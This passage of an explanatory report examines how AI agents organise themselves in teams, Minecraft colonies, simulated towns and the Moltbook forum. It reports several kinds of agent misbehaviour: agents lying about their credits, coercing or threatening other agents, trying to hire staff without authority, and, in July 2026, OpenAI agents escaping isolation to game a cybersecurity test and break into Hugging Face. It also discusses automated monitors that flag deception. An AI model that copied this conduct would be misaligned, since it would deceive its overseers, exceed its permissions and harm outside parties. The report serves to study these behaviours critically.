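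The rankings are less reliable than the general finding that arrangement matters. Each figure in the table comes from one pass through 23 tasks, so nobody knows how much the scores would change on a second pass. The designs also differ in several ways, including the number of agents and the personas written for them, so a reader can't tell from the scores whether calling an agent a Tang minister helped or whether the same workflow would have done as well with numbered agents.

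### Authority that nobody granted

Titles can mislead the agents themselves. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes tests in which one model had to complete office tasks with another's help. In the default version, the first model was a "peer coordinator" with no stated authority. In that role, the four models from companies other than Anthropic still criticised the other agent's competence and issued what the post calls existential threats. The title was evidently enough for some of them to act as if they were in charge, though the escalation scores are rough because the models rated themselves.

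Claudius, the shop agent, exceeded its authority in a different way, by trying to hire someone. After a report of shoplifting, it asked a member of staff to become its security officer and began to negotiate an hourly wage. When a colleague pointed out that it had no power to hire, it replied that the CEO would have to approve the appointment anyway. Claudius also ran a vote to name the CEO agent, and staff talked it into announcing that one of them, Mihir, had been elected as the actual CEO. The people running the project had to restore the agent, Cash, to the role. Wall Street Journal reporters later tried out the shop, and their article, which To Vima syndicated, describes how they staged a "boardroom coup" against the CEO agent.

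Those mistakes were easy to spot because staff were watching, and only snacks were at stake. Self-chosen titles are harder to supervise. If an agent names itself "compliance auditor" for one task, a person who skims the transcript may assume that somebody has audited the result, when the agent may only have written a paragraph about compliance. More than half of the role names in Dochkina's experiment appeared exactly once, so most had no track record to check that assumption against. Her proposal for governing such teams leaves the approval of standards and audits to people and the details of coordination to the agents. It remains untested, and an agent that chooses to be an auditor would fall into both categories. To find out who could have stopped a piece of work, an overseer has to check the agents' permissions and which agent's answer the software waits for, rather than rely on titles.

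## Leaders, ledgers and town halls in simulated societies

Agents working in a team have a task and usually a workflow, so they have little to decide about how they govern themselves. In a simulated society, researchers give agents a shared world and a vague goal, then let them run for hours or weeks. If agents tend to appoint leaders and pass laws, they should do so here.

In *Project Sid* (2024), an early simulation by the start-up Altera, 30 agents with identical personalities were told to create an efficient village in the video game Minecraft. Within 20 minutes they had become farmers, miners, guards and blacksmiths. In larger versions, with up to 1,000 agents, they voted on tax reforms and spread a religion, though OODA Loop's *These AI Minecraft characters did weirdly human stuff all on their own* mentions that the experimenters had nudged them through their prompts.

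### A leader from the top of the list

Civ50, which its makers reported in late October 2026, also took place in Minecraft. Y Combinator Labs, part of an American start-up investor, and Olam Labs, which builds test environments for groups of agents, gave 50 agents three hours to build a thriving civilisation. All 50 ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. According to Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado*, the designers supplied a directory of the agents, a shared space for documents, and tools for sending messages and running programs. They assigned no posts and no form of government.

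The colony had a leader almost at once. An agent called Ada was listed first in the directory, and 46 of the other 49 agents sent it their first direct message. Ada wrote a settlement plan and began to decide on building, storage and the division of tasks, and other agents asked its permission before acting. Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* reports that the whole colony sent about 5,900 messages. Ada received 616 direct messages in the three hours, roughly a tenth of that total.

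The colony found its leader without candidates or a vote. Fifty copies of one model had read the same list, and nearly all of them started at the top, much as five of Bin Tareaf's groups did in the naming game. The early lead then probably sustained itself, because an agent that has just heard from 46 others has more information about the colony than any other agent and is the sensible one to ask next. Running Civ50 again with the directory in a different order for each agent would show whether the colony still found a leader.

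Ada's authority had its greatest effect after monsters attacked the colony. Agents died 22 times on the first night, before minute 20, and 34 times by the end. A dead agent reappeared at once and lost only its equipment. But after the third night Ada suspended digging and distant exploration, and told agents to wait in lit, closed shelters until they had a short, safe task. Many did, although it meant giving up the chance to gather food and materials. This is the best evidence that Ada's role constrained other agents, but it isn't conclusive, since an agent that had already died once might have stayed inside without an order.

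### How a food record becomes power

With so many agents in shelters, food ran short, a problem the colony's leader had helped to cause. Some agents responded by becoming fishers, cooks or couriers. One, called Ines, kept a record of who was hungry and which fish each chest held.

A record like this can give its keeper power over others even if the keeper never gives an order. Suppose a courier has one cooked fish and 49 possible recipients. It can't see into the other shelters, so it looks at the ledger and takes the fish to the first agent marked as hungry. An agent that the keeper left out or wrongly marked as fed goes without, although nobody decided to deny it food. If it complains, the others will probably check the complaint against the ledger. Agents soon have a reason to stay on good terms with the keeper.

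The keeper's power depends on how easily others can do without the record. The ledger only saves couriers time if they can open the chests and ask around, but if they can't, or no longer bother to, its errors determine who gets food. An experimenter could test this by planting a false entry and watching whether couriers acted on the ledger or on what they saw. Neither Berliner Zeitung nor Ámbito describes Ines refusing anyone food, so even if the ledger gave Ines power, Ines may never have used it.

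The colony also made at least one rule. Ada threw a roast chicken to Noor, who was hungry, but a third agent, Esme, picked it up and ate it. After a review that explicitly blamed nobody, the agents decided that rations must go into chests labelled with the recipient's name and that nobody should throw food. The word "throw" had appeared in 7 messages before the incident and appeared in 125 afterwards, 85 of which were warnings. The agents evidently expected one another to follow the rule. But the same 50 agents stayed throughout, so we can't tell from Civ50 whether newcomers would have kept it.

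All this organisation did little for the colony. Four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to apply one piece of bone meal to one wheat plant. An agent called Bram wrote to eleven others asking for string to make a fishing rod, then killed a spider to get it. By the time the rod was ready, Bram was too hungry to walk to the water.

Everything known about Ada and Ines comes from a single run of Civ50, with one model and no comparison group. The researchers also matched GPT agents against Claude agents in other games, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*. The GPT team won six of seven matches in the strategy game Mindustry. The researchers thought that it acted like a hive, while the Claude team had a single leader and made decisions fairly democratically. In Civ50, however, GPT agents gathered round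 one leader within minutes. This suggests that the set-up matters more than any fixed tendency of the model to follow a leader, although a fighting team and a colony of 50 differ in too many ways to be sure.

### Five towns with the same constitution

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents and a government already in place when the simulation started. The company Emergence AI ran them for 15 days. Four towns used a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four.

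Every agent had a profession, more than 120 tools and an energy level that kept falling. An agent died if its energy reached zero, and recharging cost credits. Agents earned credits by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. They could also pay one another or steal. At the town hall, any agent could propose a law, which passed once 70% of all agents supported it. The proposer counted as a supporter, so a proposal in a town of ten needed six more. A constitution of five articles obliged everyone to vote and to exercise independent judgement. The designers gave the agents working tools for violence, theft and arson, although all three were illegal.

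In the Claude town, the agents passed twelve measures within the first simulated day, and Akkil and colleagues describe the agents as acting spontaneously. An agent called Flora proposed one of the measures, an "inaction tax" on stagnant agents. But Flora's role description already included instructions to push taxes and penalties at the town hall, and to aim for an economy in which doing nothing is expensive. Another agent, Anchor, proposed that all public research claims must be testable. The constitution already required a verifiable product or a repeatable demonstration before any claim of progress could be recognised. So the agents chose the wording and cast the votes, but the designers had come close to writing the policies themselves.

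Some of the violence also came from the prompts. Anchor's title was conflict mediator, but its role description treated complacency as the enemy and recommended physical confrontations. In the Grok town, Anchor punched another agent on the first day and shouted about punching "the complacency out". Influence was one of an agent's four needs, and the general prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to restore it, though it also warned that physical violence was criminal.

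All five towns had the same prompts, however, so the prompts can't explain why the towns turned out so differently. The table gives Akkil and colleagues' figures. The crime counts for the Gemini and Grok towns come from SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation*.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | New articles in the constitution | Share of votes in favour | Crimes | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
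| Claude | 10 | 32 | 98% | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 12 | between 55% and 85% | 683 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 15 | around 55% | 237 | 12 |
| Grok | 0 | 0 | high, on few proposals | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | no votes | few | 0 |

The Grok town died out within four days. The agents in the GPT-5-mini town made proposals but never voted on them, and starved within a week because they failed to earn energy.

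In the Claude town, agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of those votes were in favour. SAN takes this to mean that the ten agents agreed 98% of the time, but the figure covers only the votes cast. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its author had backed it, so the other three may often have had no chance to object. Still, the prompt had told agents to weigh each proposal critically and not simply vote for everything, so the instructions don't explain why nearly all the votes were in favour.

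The Claude town also had the most confirmed lies. Typically, an agent announced that it had no credits left and would shut down unless somebody sent it one, although the town's accounts showed that it still had some. Each message counted as a separate lie, so a plea sent to five neighbours counted as five. The Grok town, which lasted only four days, had about as many lies per day as the Claude town.

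### What a vote could change

When a proposal passed, an administrator, another AI agent that the residents couldn't see, carried it out. It could amend the constitution, add a tool, create or remove a resident, or change the simulation's settings. These decisions bound everyone, because the software changed whether or not a resident agreed.

Most of what the Claude town passed was text added to its constitution, which the software did not enforce. A tax could be in the constitution without any agent paying it. Akkil and colleagues counted the new articles but did not measure whether agents obeyed them. The original prohibitions were also only text. An agent could still burn down the library, and agents in the Gemini town committed 683 crimes. The software did enforce the rule on where agents could vote, by checking an agent's location and blocking votes from home.

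Even the administrator's statements were unreliable. Late in the mixed town's run, the survivors approved the creation of a new resident called Lux, and the town hall marked the decision as implemented. Lux never appeared, but the survivors still spent several days preparing for it, with a welcome protocol and a published letter about how its arrival would change everything. An overseer would have to check the state of the system to learn what a council of agents has done, since the minutes may be wrong.

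Agents also tried to trade votes. Agents in the Grok town alone made about 25 offers to buy a vote, but the researchers could confirm only two completed deals across all five towns. One was a swap of votes, and in the other the recipient returned the money. Someone who read only the messages would have thought corruption was widespread.

Deception was hard to identify even though the platform logged every action, 70,489 in all. The researchers had a language model search the log for rule-breaking, and it flagged 81 actions as deception. By checking these against the accounts and other records, the researchers confirmed 39 as lies. Another 11 belonged to experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims to see how the town would react. The rest were false alarms or impossible to check. Some of the false alarms were truthful complaints about theft and arson, so an overseer who relied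 on the model alone might have punished the victims.

Akkil and colleagues also argue that an agent's conduct depends on its neighbours. Their main example is Kade, which ran on Claude in both the Claude town and the mixed town. In the Claude town, Kade broke no rules. In the mixed town, Flora, now running on Gemini, burned down Kade's home twice, and Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, which implies that Kade absorbed the norms around it. Retaliation explains the change just as well, since nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude town.

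Their comparison between towns has a similar problem. Agents running on Grok broke rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute the difference to the restraining effect of better-behaved neighbours. But Grok played all ten characters in the first town and only three in the second, and those three didn't include the confrontational Anchor. The choice of model doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour either. Of the three agents running on Gemini in the mixed town, Flora and Mira, who had labelled each other romantic partners, committed 216 of the town's 237 violations, while Anchor committed three.

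Emergence AI ran each town several times and found the same broad pattern each time, but the published figures come from one run per town. The paper also reports some figures inconsistently, giving Flora 28 acts of arson in one place and 56 in another. The contrast between an orderly town and one with repeated arson is therefore more reliable than any single number in the table. Neither the contrast nor the numbers support a ranking of the companies' best models, because Emergence AI used each company's cheaper ones.

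### Rules that outlive their authors

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, gives agents short lives, which makes it possible to test whether laws outlast the agents that passed them. Emergence World could not test this because none of its towns ever gained a resident. In *TerraLingua*, twenty agents start on a grid and search for food. They live for at most 100 time steps and die sooner if they run out of energy, but they can use energy to produce offspring. They can also leave written notes, called artefacts, which may stay on the grid indefinitely. Any agent that reaches a note's square can read, rewrite or destroy it.

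The designers supplied no professions, council or votes, but they did give each agent personality scores, including one for dominance, partly to offset the friendliness that developers train into models. An agent that threatens its neighbours may therefore be doing so because of its assigned dominance score. A fairly small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 made the agents' decisions.

In the standard version, populations lasted 1,671 steps on average, long enough for the whole membership to change at least sixteen times. Agents built on one another's notes. In one run, early greetings and proposals to cooperate developed into a formal protocol for sharing energy and then a master plan. About 41% of a community's members read its notes, compared with 6% of outsiders.

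Some agents used notes to lay down rules. At step 2,603 of one run, an agent left an order for all beings to report to the position (0,6) or face "decisive action". From step 2,664 onwards, agents left other notes calling for independence, and one declared such mandates outdated. At step 2,790, an agent again demanded obedience in a new note and threatened to destroy anyone who collaborated without permission. No agent lives longer than 100 steps, so the author of that note was born after the first order appeared.

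It is unclear whether anyone obeyed the order. Agents in TerraLingua see the grid in coordinates centred on themselves, so unless they had some other point of reference, (0,6) was a different place for every reader and the order was impossible to follow as its author meant it. The examples show that agents inherited the language of rules and argued about it, but an institution requires more than that. *TerraLingua* leaves the question of when institutions persist across generations to future work.

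*TerraLingua* does have the kind of comparison that Civ50 lacked. In one of its eight versions, agents could write notes but couldn't see any. Shared memory and division of labour were weakest in that version, which is good evidence that written records support both. But its populations lived longest, 2,251 steps on average, and the analysis found shared norms in them more often than in any other version. Agents evidently passed on norms by talking. *TerraLingua* suggests that such norms didn't last, which is plausible, but it infers this from how often norms appeared, without tracking individual norms over time. Each version ran five times, so these comparisons are more reliable than anything in Civ50.

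The findings about norms and institutions all depend on an automated analyst, the "AI Anthropologist", because a single run could produce thousands of notes. Two Claude models filled this role after each run ended, without influencing the agents. For each agent, the analyst labelled events in the log, such as cooperation or aggression, then checked its labels against the log in a second pass. It also rated the novelty of every note five times and averaged the ratings. The researchers compared its analyses with human assessments.

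A second pass can catch careless errors, but a model that has misunderstood an exchange is likely to misunderstand it again. In Emergence World, the researchers could check an agent's claim to be poor against the accounts, but no such record can settle whether a "collaboration wiki" is an institution or just a note with that title. The method also leans towards finding institutions, because the analyst had to choose the more complex category when a note fitted two. The software identified communities from all the interactions in a run, and gave a link between parent and offspring ten times the weight of a gift of energy. Agents whose lives never overlapped could therefore belong to the same community, and some of the continuity between generations comes from how the researchers defined the groups.

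### Familiar stories with real effects

The objection that agents merely imitate what their models have read is especially strong here, because the prompts set up stories about settlers and town meetings. Civ50's prompt asked for a civilisation, and Emergence World told each agent that it lived in one and gave it a town hall and a constitution. TerraLingua gave its agents much less of a setting, but they still threatened one another in the language of film villains.

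Some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation. Ada was listed first in the directory, and stories about settlers don't usually choose a chief that way, so the directory probably influenced the choice more than the stories did. Stories about chiefs may still have strongly influenced what Ada did next. The different fates of the five towns are weaker evidence against the explanation, because each model could tend towards a different story ending.

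The usual reply is that the behaviour can have important effects wherever it comes from. The colonists in Civ50 went hungry in their shelters whether Ada's order was a considered judgement or an imitation of a disaster novel. If agents in a company start asking a coordinator for permission because people in offices do, the work is still held up until the coordinator answers. According to Berliner Zeitung, Civ50's makers recognised the colony's habits from agents that write software, which also fixate on one step or role and become overcautious when something looks risky. This was their impression, and they didn't measure it.

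This reply works for effects that have been seen in a real workplace, but it doesn't show that a finding from a game applies there. If the game's setting prompts agents to behave like villagers, they may stop when the setting is removed. Researchers could test this by giving 50 agents the same directory, the same shared documents and a similar risk of losing their tools, but describing the job as maintaining a warehouse database. If most of them still wrote to the first name in the directory and then waited for permission, the idea of founding a civilisation would explain little of that behaviour.

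## Agents that speak of unions

Unlike the simulated towns, whose agents were instructed to build a society, Moltbook only gives agents a place to talk. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026 (Lichtenberg, *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI’s latest Pandora’s box*, 2026). It works like the forum Reddit, except that only AI agents may post and people may only watch. Within days, posts there were proposing unions for AI agents, and at least two union charters have since appeared online. It is much harder to find an agent that did anything for a union, or even to establish that an agent thought of one by itself.

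### How a post reaches Moltbook

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw. Willison's *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026) describes it as an open-source personal assistant that people reach through their usual messaging apps. Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) explains how such an agent joins Moltbook. A person tells the agent to read a file of instructions. The agent then registers and receives an access key, along with a link that its owner uses to claim the account. To publish, the agent's software sends Moltbook a title, a text and the name of a community. Moltbook may first set a "reverse captcha", a puzzle meant to prove the sender is a machine.

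After that, the agent can keep posting without a separate command each time. Moltbook's documentation now recommends that it return every 30 minutes to read, reply and vote. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the usual interval in the first weeks was four hours or more.

An owner can shape an agent's posts in advance. OpenClaw agents read a file called SOUL.md, which describes their personality, and other files that cover their routine and memory. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that an agent on Moltbook is closer to a "programmable persona" than to an independent actor. An owner who writes "you care about the rights of AI workers" into SOUL.md can expect posts about unions for weeks without touching the agent again. Owners can also instruct an agent to act independently. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers put their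 own agents on Moltbook and gave one version "FULL autonomy" in its file, along with the instruction that it was "better to engage than stay silent".

An owner can also message the agent and tell it what to post, or post without it. Li explains that anyone who held an agent's key could post in its name. In the first days this included strangers, because Moltbook had left its database open with about 1.5 million keys in it, as the security firm Wiz found. The same database showed that roughly 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each.

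### The union threads

LRI, a labour-relations site for personnel managers, describes two of the threads. One, which circulated widely, summarised what human unions such as the AFL-CIO demand when employers introduce AI, including negotiations before a system goes into use and openness about how it makes decisions. The post then argued that AI systems have the same complaints, since they have no say in their own updates and nowhere to take a grievance. The other called for "AI worker unions" with collective bargaining, grievance procedures and a right to refuse unethical work.

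LRI doubts that agents wrote all this without help from people. It finds the threads interesting because they develop as a human organising campaign does, from complaints about fairness to talk of collective leverage. But imitation would produce the same pattern. In Fortune (2026), Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School also attributed Moltbook's science-fiction posts to imitation.

The Moltbook Workers Union (2026) dates its charter to 31 January, three days after Moltbook launched. Members submit proposals through GitHub, a site where programmers share and revise code, and moderators vote on them. An agent called CrabbyPatty is president and has the final say on everything. The union charges no dues, explaining, "We literally have no money." It also published ten demands, including a compliment for every completed task, eight hours of rest and a day's notice before a person wipes an agent's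 history. Most of this is plainly a joke, although a complaint about Moltbook's faulty comment function sounds real.

### The charter of the United Agentic Workers

The charter of the United Agentic Workers (2026) is much more solemn. It has thirteen articles, and the union shares its initials with the American car workers' union.

An agent joins the union by giving a "System ID" and a description of its work, such as processing invoices, to the Organizing Intelligence, which runs the union's administration. The agent then gets a numbered union card and an entry in the membership ledger. Four more ledgers cover grievances, votes, rescue missions to members in distress, and operators that the union has censured. Members must report abuse of other members, take part in votes as far as they can, show solidarity and avoid harming users. People can also join and speak, but they can't vote.

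Membership is open to any model, agent or automated process that does purposeful work, which makes the voting rules hard to apply. If a company runs a thousand copies of one model, the charter does not settle whether they have one vote or a thousand. It is also unclear what happens to an agent's membership when its run ends.

The United Agentic Workers' charter is unsigned. It ends with a declaration by "the founding members", but neither the charter nor the union's home page names any of them, gives a membership figure or mentions a grievance that anyone has filed. There seems to be no evidence elsewhere of any card, vote or action by the union.

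Judging by the wording, the text most likely came from a person working with a language model, perhaps from a prompt for a chatbot that plays a union organiser, though the wording alone can't prove it. Whoever receives a grievance must "validate the member’s experience with full seriousness and empathy", and the union announces the results of votes "with appropriate ceremony". Collective action must stay "within the bounds of rhetorical, organizational, and advocacy action" and must not endanger "actual system security". Someone writing such a prompt would have good reason to specify "actual" security, while a union would have little.

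The charter also leaves out strikes. It lists five forms of collective action: formal censure, blacklisting, advocacy campaigns, declarations of solidarity and the publication of standards. Blacklisting an operator only means warning members about it, and none of the charter's thirteen articles requires members to decline a task for the union's sake. An article in The AI Times, written in an agent's voice, goes further and proposes a guild whose members would all leave any platform that banned one of them without cause. That would be a boycott, but the article presents it only as a hypothetical.

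### Timing as evidence of human steering

Li used the timing of posts to separate human steering from agents' own behaviour. An agent left alone wakes on a schedule, so its posts should be evenly spaced. When an owner tells it to post, the post tends to fall outside that schedule. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average length. It is 0 when posts are perfectly evenly spaced and rises as the gaps become less even. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced.

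The data cover 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents from Moltbook's first fourteen days. Only 9,838 of those agents had posted the five times the method requires. The method classified 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as in between.

The labels claim more than the timing can support. At each waking, an agent decides whether to post at all. Suppose that it does so with probability $p$ and that nobody interferes. The number of wakings from one post to the next then has a mean of $1/p$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-p}/p$, which gives a coefficient of variation of

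$$\sqrt{1-p}$$

The score is below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three quarters of its wakings. An agent that posts at one waking in four scores 0.87 and falls in the middle group, even though nobody is steering it. Outages can raise the score further. If an agent posts every four hours except for one 44-hour gap among twenty, and the calculation includes that gap, it scores about 1.5 and looks human-influenced.

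The method can also err in the other direction, by missing human influence. If an owner uses SOUL.md to make an agent a union organiser and then leaves it to its schedule, its posts will be regular. Their timing can reveal a person who intervenes post by post, but it can't show that someone chose the subject beforehand.

Li's main check on the method is a shutdown in early February, after which every agent needed a new key. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li thinks this confirms the method, because people had to reconnect their agents by hand. But Li also reports that the share of autonomous agents rose to 47.9% over the first days after the restart, and explains that these agents returned before the people did because they needed no reconnecting. The two explanations can't both be right, and one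 of them would have fitted whichever kind of agent came back first.

Li also traced six themes that had made headlines, among them machine consciousness, hostility to humans and a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism. None of them started with a clearly autonomous agent, but this result is not decisive. Only 15.3% of the classified agents were clearly autonomous, and two of the six first posters could not be classified by their timing. If the other four had been picked at random, there would have been about an even chance that none was clearly autonomous.

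The change in themes after the shutdown is better evidence. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06%, which suggests that they had depended on a few people's efforts. But use of the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to suggestions in Moltbook's own instruction file rather than to owners, also fell by about three quarters.

Unions were not among the six themes, so who started the union threads remains unknown. The number of supportive replies wouldn't settle it either, because a hundred enthusiastic comments on a thread could all have come from one operator. Four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments Li collected, nearly all of them on a single day. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one operator controlled all four.

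### What owners don't control

Other studies suggest that owners have less control than *When Agents Talk* implies. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that their posts matched their declared personas only weakly, and that the match weakened as they interacted more. Agents posted more after a post had earned many upvotes. They also picked up the norms of particular communities and objected when others broke them. This is some evidence that agents enforce conventions that no owner wrote, although objecting in a comment takes almost no effort.

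A weak match with the owner's persona doesn't prove independence, because the model's habits and the platform's instructions also shape what an agent writes. *Form Without Function* (2026) separates these two influences by looking at what changed when Moltbook changed its instructions. The study attributes the volume of posts, comments, upvotes and spam to the instructions because it shifted, and the flattering tone and uniform vocabulary to the models because they stayed the same. Hard limits changed behaviour overnight, whereas agents largely ignored guidance. Agents would probably also ignore much of a charter that no software enforces.

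Moltbook is less like a society than its scale can suggest. Its agents almost never answer one another, so it would be difficult to organise a strike among them. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents and found many of the statistical patterns of human forums, such as a small share of members producing much of the activity. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) also finds a well-connected network, but discusses whether the posting is social at all or an "as-if performance". Li's figures suggest it is a performance. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, against 20% to 30% in human networks.

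Moltbook also does not look like the start of a movement. Meta bought it in March 2026. Exame examined 24,538 posts and found that ten accounts wrote 52% of its sample from June to September, compared with 6% in the early phase. The share of posts about consciousness and existence fell from 5.4% to 1.1%, while more than a quarter of posts were now about the engineering of agents. Exame did not count posts about unions.

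### Tedious work and political opinions

Owners may have planted the union talk on Moltbook, so a cleaner test is to give agents no political prompting and see whether bad working conditions produce such talk. Alex Imas, Jeremy Nguyen and Andrew Hall ran this test in an experiment that Imas describes in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*. The economics blog Marginal Revolution discussed it in February 2026 in *Can you turn your AIs into Marxists?*. The researchers told each agent that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had it summarise a technical document under a set of rules. They varied four things, in every combination.

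| Condition | Versions |
|---|---|
| Work | Accepted quickly with clear feedback, or sent back five or six times without a reason |
| Pay | Equal, or unequal because of performance, a coin flip or a bias towards a human-operated system |
| Manager | Respectful, or curt and hierarchical |
| Stakes | None mentioned, or a warning that weak workers might be "shut down and replaced" |

There were 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Afterwards each agent rated political statements on a scale from 1 to 7 and wrote tweets and opinion pieces about its experience.

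Only the work clearly affected the views that agents expressed. Agents whose summaries were repeatedly rejected expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system, and agreed more that society needs "radical restructuring". Neither the manager's manner nor the pay had a large effect, even when a coin flip decided which agents were paid more. A likelier explanation than a reaction to injustice is that five or six rounds of pointless rejection filled more of the agent's prompt than one sentence about pay did. If agents were reacting to injustice, arbitrary pay would probably have mattered more.

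The shift in faith in the system was 2% to 5% of the scale, or about a third of a point at most. For Claude, which reacted most, the shift was 0.6 standard deviations, which researchers usually count as a medium to large effect. Such a small shift can be a sizeable effect because a model gives much the same answers each time. With an effect of that size, if someone picked one tedious session and one easy session at random, the agent in the tedious one would express less faith in the system roughly two times out of three.

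Support for unions rose noticeably only with Claude. In the tweets and opinion pieces, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the political words that best distinguished the texts about tedious work from those about easy work. But a word can distinguish the two groups well without being common, as long as it hardly appears in the easy-work texts.

A follow-up of 320 sessions tested whether these attitudes could pass from one agent to the next. Agents wrote a short note for a future instance of themselves that would work in a different setting. New agents then read the notes and did the easy version of the job. On average, agents that read notes from tedious sessions expressed less faith in the system than their own easy work would explain. Imas calls this part preliminary, but it may be the most useful finding for overseers. The notes described working conditions and rarely mentioned politics, so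 a person who searched them for words like "union" would have found very little.

The notes weren't calls to action, either. Imas quotes one in which Gemini advises its successor to look for a way to be heard and, if there is none, to "simply execute the task as given".

The experiment measured what agents said about the system, not whether they worked less or refused tasks. Imas and his co-authors plan to study shirking and sabotage later. They concede that the agents may have been playing a role, and that some of what the agents wrote showed that they knew they were in a study. The design gave the agents no way to confer, so any support for unions came from agents answering alone. ThePrint's *Overworked AI agents are turning ‘Marxists’. Stanford experiment shows why* (2026) reported that mistreated agents had demanded collective bargaining rights. That wording makes survey answers and short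 essays sound like a dispute with an employer.

### A spoof about strikes

*Towards Computational Social Dynamics of Semi-Autonomous AI Agents* (Lidarity, Ionize and colleagues, 2026) is a joke paper that reports strikes by AI agents. It claims to draw on 14 months of observing 2,847 working systems. It describes a union for language models called United Bots, a more radical one called United Console Workers, and an "AI Security Council" that settles disputes between factions. The first two authors are listed as "S.O. Lidarity" and "U.N. Ionize". The council's secretary is Maxwell's Demon, an imaginary creature from a thought experiment in physics, and is paid in cookies. The paper lists among its limitations the risk that "readers who missed the jokes" will take the theory too seriously.

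The paper is formatted like a real study, with theorems and a table of populations, but it contains no data that anyone could check. Its membership records are "confidential" and its observers' logs "have been destroyed to protect sources". In its story, 40% of all language models in commercial use refused to write marketing copy at the same moment in March 2025, which the marketing industry would have noticed if it had happened.

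The spoof also argues that agent organisations are inevitable, and someone could easily make a similar argument in earnest. According to the paper, an overseer would need complete information to prevent all organisation, and no overseer has it, so organisation will emerge in the gaps. But these premises only show that an overseer can't guarantee prevention, not that agents will organise. The conclusion also requires agents to have both a reason to organise and a way of doing it, which the paper supplies with "solidarity photons".

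### How to tell a union from talk of one

*Moltbook*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, raises the right question about the forum's religions. If one of them forbids its followers to use tools on the Sabbath, do they actually stop? For a union, the similar question is whether a group of agents withholds work, or puts a joint demand to somebody who could grant it. No record from Moltbook or either union shows agents withholding work. The ten demands of the Moltbook Workers Union look like a joint demand, but there is no evidence of how many agents backed them, and they are addressed to humans in general rather than to somebody who could grant them. The Minecraft colonists who stayed in their shelters on Ada's advice probably came closer to collective action, though no account of that colony mentions a union.

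What looks like a strike or a joint demand may not be collective action. If a thousand copies of a model refuse the same harmful request, they may appear to be on strike, but each would have refused alone because of its training. If five hundred accounts send a company the same demand, one person may be running them all with a script.

An experiment could tell these apart. Researchers could set up forty agents to summarise documents, all with the same model and instructions, and deduct points for unfinished work. Half of the agents would read a message board on which other agents propose stopping until the manager explains why summaries keep being sent back, while the other half would read ordinary chatter. If only the first half stop, the proposal had an effect, though they might simply be following the latest text in their prompts. The researchers should therefore also vary how many colleagues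 have promised to join. An agent that takes part in a strike should be more willing to stop when enough others will stop too, whereas an agent that merely obeys the message should stop either way.

This would show whether agents can act on a call to strike. To find out whether they would issue one themselves, the researchers would have to start with an empty board and no mention of unions in any agent's instructions. In both versions, the manager should eventually give the explanation. Agents that were bargaining for it should then go back to work, while agents acting out a story about a strike might well keep striking.

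## How OpenAI's agents divided their work on a message board in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had not been told to organise ended up sharing an initially empty message board by accident. The company had meant to isolate them, but they found a way to exchange messages. They used it to try to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. As they did this, they assigned jobs, made rules about shared files and developed a way to prove who had sent a message.

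People had arranged very little of this division of work. On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and computing budget. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says some of its training lets agents delegate work to one another, but nobody gave these agents a manager, job titles or a means of voting.

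But the test gave many of the agents the same problem. Each agent was supposed to solve its task by one specified method, and for some tasks that method couldn't work. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents stuck on different tasks therefore shared an interest in learning how the scoring worked.

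### From one request for help to 1,200 agents

Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas where other agents might see it. Other agents saw the request and quickly worked out how to reply. Wijk and colleagues counted 53 agents and 1,188 messages after three hours, and 76 agents and 1,953 messages after six. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and the board held more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

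The agent that founded the board didn't realise it had done so. Its reasoning shows that it thought many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment. Some had already been exchanging messages elsewhere for about five hours, but the new board soon had far more users.

The board was one long list of short text entries. It had no accounts or moderators, and an agent could post under any name. The table shows the kinds of message Wijk and colleagues found for 7 to 13 July, leaving out files and entries that they couldn't classify.

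| Kind of message | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
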